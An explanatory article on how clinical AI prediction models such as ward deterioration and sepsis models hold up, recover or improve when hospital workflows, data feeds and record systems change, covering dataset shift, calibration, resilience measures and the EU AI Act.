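# Anti-fragility and robustness of AI systems when their deployment environment changes

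## What can change around an AI system once it is in use?

An AI system is robust if its performance holds when its deployment environment changes, resilient if its performance recovers after a drop, and anti-fragile if it improves because of the change. The deployment environment is everything the system depends on in use: the people or cases it handles, the data feeds, the software around it and the routines of its users. This environment differs from the one in which developers tested the system, and it keeps changing.

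Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) observe in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that healthcare still relies mainly on static predictive models, whose parameters do not change after release. If such a model becomes less accurate, the cause has to lie outside it, so hospitals are a good place to study the effects of a changing environment.

A hospital might use a frozen model that reads the electronic records of patients on general wards and estimates each patient's probability of clinical deterioration within the next 24 hours. Clinical deterioration is a worsening that raises a patient's risk of complications and death. Developers need an event they can count, so they usually choose one such as an unplanned move to intensive care. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a real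 model of this kind, which uses 97 inputs to estimate the risk of death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

### From the bedside to the alert

Suppose a woman is recovering from bowel surgery and her breathing has quickened. A nurse counts 26 breaths a minute. This count matters because the most important input to eCARTv5 is the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours. That input also depends on how often the ward measures breathing. If the ward starts measuring every two hours instead of every eight, the highest value in a day will tend to rise even if no patient is breathing faster, because there are more values to choose from.

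Data latency is the delay between an event and its arrival in the data the model reads. If a nurse counts a patient's breaths at 14:00 but enters the count at 14:40, the latency is 40 minutes. If the nurse never enters the count, the field stays empty. Input missingness is the share of expected input fields that are absent when the model makes its prediction. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked both quantities for four hospital systems. Staffing, a new form or a local habit can change either one. In one of the three health systems that tested eCARTv5, trends in respiratory rate were missing more often than elsewhere, and Churpek and colleagues suspect that staff there recorded the rate less often.

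Software then has to carry the entry to the model, and this step leaves more room for error than an outsider might expect. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues, 2024) describes a ward deterioration tool whose builders found about ten variables for blood pressure, depending on how staff took it and how the patient was positioned, and two separate systems for the patient's location. The tool ran every 15 minutes. The 14:15 run would miss the woman's new count and use the previous one, say 18 breaths at 10:00. The first run to include the 26 would be at 14:45.

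A data feed can fail without producing an error message. When eCARTv5 has no new value for an input, it carries the last one forward (for lactate and blood gases, only for 24 hours). This is a sensible way to handle gaps, but it can make a patient look stable when the connection has been lost. Routine software updates can also cause problems. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that an update can change how a variable is defined internally, so that a model receives different data under the same name.

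Even without a fault, live data differ from the tidier data that researchers extract later. Churpek and colleagues scored the same 162,335 admissions using both kinds of data. The live system produced 17.1 million scores with a mean of 53 out of 100, while the later extract produced 15.3 million with a mean of 49. They suggest that staff corrections and backdated vital signs explain part of the gap. In the woman's case, an extract pulled a month later could show 26 breaths at 14:00, even though that reading was not available to the 14:15 run.

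A frozen model gives the same score for the same inputs, but people can change whom they apply it to. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a model that predicts suicidal behaviour, and Davis and colleagues tracked how many flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the median rose to 136. Among the original kind of patient, it was 22.

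A score triggers an alert only when it reaches a threshold, which people set earlier, often using older data. The number of alerts can double without any change to the threshold if something upstream raises the scores. An alert's effect also depends on whether staff respond. The tool that Poddar and colleagues describe paged the nurse and the doctors, who were supposed to confer and examine the patient. *From model failure to system harm* reports that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, so the same alert can have less effect in its second year than in its first month.

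How staff respond to a prediction affects the data later used to judge it. If a doctor treats the woman at 15:00 and she never needs intensive care, the record shows a high risk and no event, which looks like a false alarm. Whether she goes to intensive care also depends on whether a bed is free. Staff can't score the prediction until they know the true outcome. Kopanitsa puts this delay, called label lag, at 24 to 72 hours for a ward deterioration model and 3 to 14 days for a sepsis model. Missing data and latency can be measured when the model makes the prediction.

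### Dataset shift

Statisticians have a compact way to describe all this. Let X stand for the inputs for one patient at one moment, including which fields are empty. Let Y be 1 if the patient deteriorates within 24 hours and 0 otherwise. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution in the data that developers used to build the model and the one that the model meets in use. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

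P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

P(X) describes which patients and records appear. P(Y given X) is the risk for a patient with a particular record, which the model is meant to estimate. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) distinguishes three basic kinds of shift.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a hospital that updates its diagnostic screening, after which some laboratory values that a model relies on become scarce.

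Prior probability shift is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcome. In a bad influenza season, for example, 6% of ward patients might deteriorate rather than 4%.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y given X), so the same record now implies a different risk. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes how this could happen when a model moves to a hospital that intervenes earlier, so that fewer patients in the same physiological state deteriorate. A new laboratory test can also cause concept shift. Older tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only after a heart attack, but newer high-sensitivity tests are positive in a variety of conditions. A model that interprets a positive result from a newer test as if it came from an older one will overstate the risk.

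Textbooks usually define each kind of shift in isolation, so that pure covariate shift leaves P(Y given X) unchanged and pure prior probability shift leaves P(X given Y) unchanged. Wan and colleagues drop those conditions because the shifts tend to occur together in clinical data. This makes sense because the overall event rate, P(Y), is the average of P(Y given X) over all patients. If a hospital admits frailer patients, P(Y) will normally rise even if the risk for each type of patient is unchanged.

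The distinctions still matter for repair. If only P(X) has changed, a model that estimated the risks correctly for the new kinds of patient remains correct, though it may have had few such patients to learn from. If P(Y) has changed, the usual remedy is to adjust one constant in the model. Concept shift is harder to repair because someone has to re-estimate the relationship between inputs and outcome, or add new inputs. It is also harder to notice. Analysts can compare inputs between two periods straight away, but detecting a change in P(Y given X) requires outcomes, which come late. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* compares inputs in this way for a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationally. It reports the standardised mean difference for each input, which is the gap between the two periods' averages in units of standard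 deviation, and treats 0.1 or more as large.

### How one workflow change can cause all three

When people change how they work, the availability, timing or meaning of a model's inputs can change too. Kopanitsa calls this workflow-induced drift, and it can shift every part of the joint distribution at once.

Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises in severe illness. Churpek and colleagues note that clinicians tend to order the test only for patients who are already deteriorating, so the existence of a result is itself informative. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 ward patients, 50 deteriorate. Doctors order lactate for 100 of the 1,000, and 20 of those 100 deteriorate. A model trained on these records will associate a filled lactate field with a 20% risk.

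The hospital then adds lactate to its standard order set, the bundle of tests that a doctor requests with one click when a patient is admitted. All 1,000 patients now have a lactate result. Suppose the extra results also lead doctors to treat some patients sooner, which prevents 10 of the 50 deteriorations.

- P(X) changes, because the share of patients with a lactate result goes from 10% to 100%.
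- P(Y) changes, because the share who deteriorate falls from 5% to 4%.
- P(Y given X) changes, because the risk among patients with a lactate result falls from 20% to 4%.

Routine order sets can inflate a model's risk scores even when the model and the patients stay the same. Once a test is ordered routinely, a filled field for that test is almost meaningless, but the model still adds risk for it. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* warns of this problem. It cites research in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did.

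### Ranking, risk and alerts

Whether a shift does damage depends on the measure used. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard measures, three groups of which matter here.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who deteriorate above patients who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If every patient who deteriorated is paired with every patient who did not, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who deteriorated had the higher predicted risk. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. eCARTv5 reached 0.828 on live data. In the comparison of live scores with the later extract of the same admissions, the AUROC was 0.817 for the live scores and 0.825 for the extract.

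Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should deteriorate. Two numbers summarise calibration, and both are calculated using the logit of the predicted risk p, which is ln(p / (1 − p)).

- The calibration intercept is the constant that analysts must add to every logit to make the total predicted number of events match the observed number. The ideal is 0. A positive value means that the model's risks are too low on average, a negative value that they are too high.
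- The calibration slope is the multiplier on the logit that best fits the outcomes, and the ideal is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A slope above 1 means that they are too timid.

Some papers, such as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, estimate the intercept and slope together, so their intercepts are not interchangeable with the one above. On live data, eCARTv5 had an intercept of 0.36 and a slope of 1.07. Its predictions matched observed rates well at low scores but understated the risk at high ones.

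Threshold-based measures describe a model's alerts. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the model raises an alert. The alert rate is the share of all predictions that reach the threshold. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that precede a deterioration. In the retrospective test of eCARTv5, a threshold of 93 out of 100 gave a sensitivity of 51.8% and a positive predictive value of 9.0%. Raising the threshold to 97 cut the sensitivity to 38.6% and raised the positive predictive value to 14.2%. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice of threshold should depend on how harmful false alarms and missed deteriorations are. For example, a threshold of 25% suits a ward that will accept three false alarms for every true one.

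AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change it. Six invented patients illustrate what this can mean on a ward with a risk threshold of 0.25. Patients A and B will deteriorate and the other four will not. The columns give the model's predictions in normal conditions, after a fault in the data feed that cuts every predicted risk to a quarter of its value, and after a new order set that inflates every predicted risk.

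| | Normal | Feed fault | New order set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (deteriorates) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| B (deteriorates) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.038 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.26 |
| Deteriorations predicted (observed: 2) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 1.95 | −1.72 |
| Alerts | 3 | 0 | 6 |
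| Sensitivity | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Under every condition, the model ranks the two patients who deteriorate above the four who do not. Yet after the feed fault the ward gets no alerts and misses both patients, and after the new order set it gets an alert for all six. Because the ranking is preserved, adding the calibration intercept to each logit is enough to restore the original three alerts in both cases, but the hospital can calculate that intercept only once it knows who deteriorated. Real faults seldom preserve the ranking this neatly, and six patients are too few to estimate a calibration slope.

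## How do robustness, resilience and anti-fragility differ?

Robustness, resilience and anti-fragility are three ways a system can respond to a stressor. A stressor is a specified change or disturbance in the deployment environment, with a stated size and duration. To apply the terms, an evaluator also has to state which stressors count, how much performance a robust system may lose and what level a resilient system has to regain. Many authors use these terms differently, and some of the disagreements are older than the AI literature.

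### Where the words come from

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes stability from resilience. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb change while keeping the same relationships between populations.

Holling's main example was the spruce-fir forest of eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect, is very rare there for decades, then multiplies when a run of dry years coincides with mature stands of fir. There had been six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Each one devastates the mature fir but leaves more of the spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out, and young fir then grows back. The forest is unstable because its populations swing wildly, but Holling concluded that this instability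 makes it enormously resilient. Many engineers now use "resilience" to mean a quick return to normal, which is closer to what Holling called stability.

Engineers have since used the word in several senses. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorts them into four groups, and each would lead a hospital to look for something different in a model that predicts deterioration:

- Rebound is a return to equilibrium after a trauma. Alerts go back to normal once someone repairs the data feed.
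- Robustness is a plain synonym for resilience in some writing. Alerts hardly change when the ward adopts a new charting form.
- Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness, the capacity to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past its limits. Nurses switch to a paper early-warning score when the feed goes down.
- Sustained adaptability belongs to the network around a system, which stays able to adapt to later surprises. The hospital keeps engineers, logs and spare capacity for changes that nobody has foreseen.

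Improving a system in one of these senses can make it worse in another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make recovery harder.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer and former options trader, coined the word anti-fragile because he knew of no word for the exact opposite of fragile. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, a paper on AI safety, quote his comparison: "The resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better." Most engineers would call something that resists shocks and stays the same robust rather than resilient. For Jin and Lee, a robust system performs stably under known or bounded disturbances, a resilient one bounces back like a rubber band, and an anti-fragile one uses unexpected events to widen the range of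 conditions in which it operates safely.

*Beyond Resilience* (Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday, 2026), a paper on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, arranges five states in a progression: fragile, reliable, robust, resilient and anti-fragile. A reliable system works well in familiar conditions but has little ability to adapt to others. This would describe a ward model that scores well on its home hospital's past records and has never been run in different conditions.

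A progression of this kind suggests that an anti-fragile system must already be resilient. *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*, Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola's report on a 2024 seminar of researchers and engineers, includes a different view. One working group defined antifragility as a system's ability to improve its own resilience while it runs, and stressed that such a system need not be resilient yet. For example, a hospital that cuts its recovery time from 20 weeks to 15 has improved, but 15 weeks of poor alerts may still be unacceptable. The group's view seems better because it separates whether a system is becoming more resilient from how resilient it already is.

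### Standards and the law

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws its definitions from an international vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A resilient system can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment, and degrades safely and gracefully when necessary. The framework also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function, so the term covers both withstanding a disruption and recovering from it.

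European law does not separate these terms clearly either. Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those used for hiring and credit assessment as well as AI in many regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must perform consistently throughout their life cycle and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies, including those in the environment where they operate. Under the same paragraph, providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but a backup that takes over after a failure could as easily count as resilience. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define its terms. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argue that robustness and cybersecurity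 both amount to resilience against disruptions of performance.

Article 15 sets no numerical limit on lost performance and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 13 matters more in practice when the environment changes, because it requires the instructions for use to describe the robustness that the provider has tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. For a ward model, these circumstances would seem to include a new order set or a change in how often nurses take observations. Neither article requires a system to improve after a disturbance. If a system keeps learning after release, Article 15 requires its developers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

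The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks each amendment in the text, shows no change to the wording of Article 15. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. These products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The regulation also allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for some of these products if the product's own legislation protects people at least as well.

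### Measuring robustness

Since the standards leave the numbers open, whoever evaluates a system has to choose them. Let U₀ be the system's performance in normal conditions and U(s) its performance under stressor s. For a stated set of k stressors, two measures are useful:

average drop = the sum of U₀ − U(s) over all stressors, divided by k

worst performance = the smallest U(s) in the set

If the hospital sets a minimum performance L, the system is robust when its worst performance is at least L. The invented figures below are AUROCs for two models that both score 0.80 in normal conditions.

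| Stressor | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| New charting form | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| A third of respiratory rates missing | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Influenza season | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Laboratory results two hours late | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Laboratory feed lost | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Average drop | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Worst performance | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The average drop is the same for both models, but with a limit of 0.70 only model Q is robust. Model P depends heavily on the laboratory feed. If the feed fails for only a few hours a year, P would have the better time-weighted average, and a hospital with a good backup for its laboratory data might reasonably prefer it. A hospital without a backup should probably prefer Q, because patients can deteriorate during those few hours.

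Both measures depend on the list of stressors. Adding a stressor can lower the worst performance but never raise it, so a short list can make a system look more robust than it is. Jin and Lee treat a claim that a system has passed "the" robustness test as a warning sign, because developers may trust a certificate beyond the conditions it covers. Their concern is fair, but it is an objection to leaving the list unstated more than to the measures themselves.

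The choice of performance measure matters just as much. In the earlier example of six patients, the feed fault cut sensitivity from 100% to 0% but left the AUROC at 1, so the model would have appeared perfectly robust in a test that recorded only the AUROC.

### Measuring resilience

Robustness can be measured at a single moment, but resilience needs a record of performance over time. Three quantities summarise such a record. The depth of loss is the largest gap between baseline and actual performance. The recovery time runs from the start of the loss until performance is acceptable again. The area between the baseline and the actual curve combines size and duration:

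area = ∫ [U₀ − U(t)] dt

When t is in weeks and U is a score, the area is in score-weeks. A system that scores 0.01 below its baseline for ten weeks loses 0.1 score-weeks.

Suppose two systems both start at 0.80. System A falls to 0.72 and recovers linearly over eight weeks. System B falls to 0.76 and stays there.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Time to return to 0.80 | 8 weeks | never |
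| Area lost by week 4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Area lost by week 8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Area lost by week 16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

By week 8, A's loss is a triangle with an area of ½ × 8 × 0.08, and B's is a rectangle with an area of 8 × 0.04. Both come to 0.32 score-weeks, so the area alone does not distinguish a system that has fully recovered from one that has not recovered at all. The comparison also depends on when observation ends, because B has the smaller loss up to week 4 and A has the smaller loss up to week 16. Any report of the area should therefore include the length of the observation period, the depth and the recovery time.

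A system's performance can also be judged against a target or an acceptable threshold instead of a baseline. Burton and colleagues report a working group's discussion of a robot that monitors patients in an emergency department's waiting room, with performance defined as patients served per hour. The group borrowed several measures from control theory, the study of how to hold a machine near a target, including settling time, which is how long a system takes to get back near its target and stay there. Because the group also cared about worst cases, it added an acceptable threshold and measured how long performance stayed below it and the area between the threshold and the performance curve during that time.

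If the hospital's threshold is 0.75, system A is below it for three weeks, with a total shortfall of 0.045 score-weeks, and system B never falls below it. By the definitions used here, B is robust to this stressor and A is resilient. If the threshold is 0.78, A takes six weeks to reach it and B never does, so A is still resilient but B is neither. The label depends on the threshold, and a hospital that chooses the threshold after seeing the curves can make almost any system look good.

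System C goes through the same fall and recovery as A. When a similar change comes a year later, C falls only to 0.76 and recovers in four weeks, losing 0.08 score-weeks, a quarter of its first loss. A score calculated from the first event alone would be identical for A and C. Burton and colleagues describe a proposal to define antifragility by comparing a system's resilience in two consecutive periods, which informally makes it the first derivative of resilience. The periods have to be long enough to contain a statistically meaningful number of disruptions.

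By that standard, C is only a candidate. The second change may have been milder than it looked, or C may have improved for a reason unrelated to the first, such as a planned software upgrade. Flowerday and colleagues therefore ask whether the system performs measurably better on the same bounded stressor after the event than before it. They and others have also written this condition as formulas.

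### What counts as the system

A frozen model can be robust, but it cannot recover by itself. If its performance returns, either the environment has gone back to how it was or someone has changed something. For example, when engineers repair a broken data feed, the stressor ends and performance returns without any change to the model. An evaluator who records only the dip and the return could easily credit the model with the recovery. It helps to note when the stressor ended and to measure recovery while the stressor is still present.

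The word "system" can cover more than the model, and a model together with the people who maintain it can be resilient even though the model alone is not. Burton and colleagues use a standard division from research on self-adapting software, between a managed system that performs the task and a managing system that monitors and adjusts it. The managing system monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using a shared store of knowledge. In a hospital, most of the managing system may be people. An analyst notices that lactate results have become ten times as common, a doctor explains the new order set, a team decides how to correct the model, and an engineer installs the correction.

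Engineers in transport make a similar distinction. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and the car industry, concentrates on the machine-learning component and discusses the wider system only under resilience. It covers robustness in a chapter of its own.

Burton and colleagues point out that a fleet of autonomous cars can be anti-fragile, as well as a single car. The same could be true of a group of ten hospitals. If one hospital's model fails after a change of laboratory supplier, and the other nine then fix their models before they fail in the same way, the group has gained from the failure, although the patients at the first hospital have not.

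Defining a system broadly enough to include its staff creates a problem, because people can make almost any system recover with enough effort. Flowerday and colleagues describe an industrial plant that keeps running after a disruption through manual overrides, temporary workarounds and exhausted operators, though its structure is no better than before. If the staff count as part of the system, so does their work, and a claim that a hospital recovered in two weeks should include the hours they spent on the recovery. Otherwise, a system that needs an afternoon of repairs looks the same as one that needs a month of overtime.

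### Hard cases

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, often by averaging them. If one model relies on lactate and the lactate feed fails, the others limit the loss of accuracy. This redundancy makes the ensemble robust, but only if the models do not all depend on the same feed. Like a single frozen model, an ensemble with fixed weights does not recover. An ensemble that shifts weight away from models that have recently performed badly could be resilient. It would be anti-fragile only if the failure left it better prepared for the next one.

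A model that staff switch off in time is harder to classify because its safety and usefulness can change separately, so separate curves for risk and utility describe it better than one label. The seminar that Burton and colleagues report took as its baseline a resilient system that stays within its safety limit while its utility drops to zero. Whether this is good enough depends on whether doing nothing is safe. Losing the alerts for a day may do little harm on a ward where nurses still check patients at regular intervals, but switching off the model creates a new danger if those checks have been cut because staff trust the alerts. Article 14 of the AI Act provides for a stop button that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but someone has to establish that such a state exists.

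Some protections preserve a larger asset but are used up in the process. Flowerday and colleagues call this sacrificial robustness, and give the examples of a heat shield that burns away and explosive armour that detonates outwards to protect a vehicle. Both need replacing afterwards. A hospital's spare capacity can be used up in a similar way. When a model's alerts become unreliable, a ward can ask its nurses to double-check every patient. This protects patients for a while but uses up time and goodwill that the ward may need again soon. The system is then less able to withstand a second shock, even if its performance never dropped during the first.

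People are most likely to call a system anti-fragile when it is routinely retrained. Suppose a hospital retrains its model every three months, and after a disruptive change the next version scores 0.82 where the old one scored 0.80. The retraining has at least restored performance, so the hospital's system is resilient. But the extra 0.02 may come from three more months of data, and an uneventful quarter might have produced the same gain. To call the system anti-fragile, the hospital would need evidence that the disruption itself caused the improvement.

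### Is anti-fragility only a new name for learning?

A sceptic could say that anti-fragility is just learning or adaptation, since a system that handles a disturbance better the second time has done one or the other, and machine learning has long had words for both. Specialists at the seminar disagreed about whether anti-fragility requires learning. One working group deliberately left learning out of its definition to include systems that improve by other means. Participants in another session agreed that the ability to learn from external events is what separates anti-fragility from resilience.

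Jin and Lee answer the objection by comparing anti-fragility with existing methods. Robust optimisation seeks the best worst-case performance within a fixed set of disturbances. Continual learning updates a model on new data without letting it forget the old, mainly to maintain performance. Adversarial training does use failures, since developers retrain the model on inputs designed to fool it. But they usually do this in separate rounds between versions, so they patch each weakness only after someone has found it. Jin and Lee also don't count a filter that learns to block harmful outputs as anti-fragile, because the model behind it may not change.

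On this account, an anti-fragile system would also seek out stressors safely, or treat surprises as its main source of learning. It would use failures to widen the range of conditions in which it is safe, including conditions it has not encountered. It would also adapt continuously, perhaps without waiting for human intervention.

Two of these demands, seeking stressors and adapting continuously, concern how the system improves. A hospital team that repaired its model by hand once a year could still end up with a system that had gained from disturbance. The wider range of safe operation concerns results, and a hospital could test for it by exposing the system to a change that is new to it. The exclusion of filters also seems to depend more on where the system's boundary is drawn than on how filters work. If a filter counts as part of the system and improves after each attack, then the system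 has improved.

Another reply came from a group at the seminar that distinguished adaptation from a change in how a system adapts. In its scheme, a controller handles disturbances within a familiar range, and a higher-level controller searches for a replacement when a disturbance falls outside that range. For example, a hospital might correct its model every month by adjusting one constant to match the latest rate of deterioration. This adaptation works for a bad influenza season, but it fails when a new order set changes the meaning of a lactate result, because no single constant can correct for that. If the hospital then adds an input for whether a test was routine and requires the software team to announce new order sets, the next new order set should do less damage. The hospital has changed how it adapts, and the word "learning" alone would not distinguish this change from the monthly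 correction.

Learning also does not guarantee improvement. Suppose a model's alerts lead doctors to treat high-risk patients early, and most of those patients stay well. Retraining the model on their records may lower the risk scores it gives similar patients, because the records show mostly good outcomes.

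## How does a change in hospital workflow harm a model that has not changed?

A frozen model keeps applying the patterns in its training records after the hospital has changed the workflow that produced them. Researchers have described five ways this causes harm. The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2021, and newer studies, especially of a widely used sepsis model, suggest which weaknesses remain.

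### Test orders carry information

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well a laboratory test's result and the timing of its order predict a patient's survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. For each of 272 common tests, they built models to predict whether a patient would still be alive about three years later. Some models used the test's result, and others used the hour and day of the order and the time since the previous one. All of them included the patient's age, sex and race.

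For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), whether the test was ordered at all was associated with survival. For 174 tests, the result or the timing predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of those (68%). The supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter gives 86% as the share of tests for which timing mattered more than the result, but this seems to be a mix-up of the two percentages.

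Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count from a test at 4 p.m. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well, so the time of the test is a better indicator of a patient's health than the count.

The meaning of a test's timing depends on the hospital's timetable. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals usually collect blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A test outside the usual window often reflects a clinician's concern. If a hospital moves its routine collection to 4 a.m., a test at that hour is no longer a sign of illness. Agniel and colleagues showed that the signal exists, but they did not observe such a change, and their study does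 not show how much accuracy a deployed model would lose without the signal. A model with dozens of inputs might get some of the same information from elsewhere in the record.

When a test becomes routine, as with the lactate order set in the earlier example, both P(X) and P(Y given X) change. Calibration would probably worsen first, because scores rise across the whole ward, while the ranking loses only the information carried by the doctor's decision to order the test. The ranking worsens more if only half the wards adopt the order set, because the model then scores their patients higher than equally ill patients elsewhere.

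A weekly count of orders per patient, broken down by test and hour, would show the change before outcomes are known. It also helps to know beforehand how much a model depends on ordering habits. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* separately reports how much measurement patterns contribute to a newer model built on 39 laboratory measurements.

### A new record system changes the variables

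In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that held its intensive-care records. Heart rate, which was item 211 in the old system, became item 220045 in the new one. The hospital's records from 2001 to 2012 make up MIMIC-III, a public database that researchers have used to build many clinical models. To protect patients' privacy, the public version shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, so most researchers could not train a model on earlier years and test it on later ones.

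Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the true years of the records. They used the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die there. In the test most favorable to the models, they retrained each model every year on all earlier data and tested it on the next year. They did this once with the 181 laboratory and vital-sign items as the software stored them, and once after experts grouped items with the same clinical meaning into 68 categories. The table gives the largest fall in AUROC between the first test year, 2003, and any later year. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for data that arrive over time.

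| Model | Items as stored | Items grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Even yearly retraining did not protect the models that used the stored items, because records from before the switch contained almost nothing under the new item numbers. Only GRU-D, which handles missing values explicitly, began to recover, and it needed about two years of new data. Automatic grouping based on a medical dictionary helped two of the four models somewhat. The expert grouping worked best, but it applies only to this database, so clinicians at another hospital would have to make their own.

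In 2008, the distribution of the model's inputs, P(X), changed because fields that had been full went empty and new ones appeared, even though the patients' bodies had not changed. Ranking suffered badly because a model whose main inputs are empty for everyone has little left to tell patients apart. Slower changes can harm calibration more than ranking. Nestor and colleagues cite earlier work on acute kidney injury in which models' calibration deteriorated over nine years, while their ranking ability largely held.

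The fall of 0.29 is probably close to a worst case. A hospital that plans a migration would normally connect the old heart-rate field to the new one, which is much of what the expert grouping did. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, call this kind of work preemptive, meaning that a team tracks planned technical changes and adjusts the affected models beforehand. If the team overlooks a field, the rate of missing inputs should reveal the mistake on the first day. An ordinary test on shuffled records would have hidden most of the problem. The random forest scored 0.82 on the stored items when the years were mixed together, but averaged 0.76 across the years in their true order.

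### Patients and practice change together

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that the model produced too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

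In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, with at most one per patient per day. The table gives daily figures by week for all 24 hospitals combined.

| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
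| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fourth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%.

Two papers explain this rise differently. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the alerts at Michigan spurious and says the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept shift, since a fever that once pointed to a bacterial infection now often came from a virus. Wong and colleagues think that cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share of patients with alerts, in which case many of the alerts may have been right. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan is an author of both papers.

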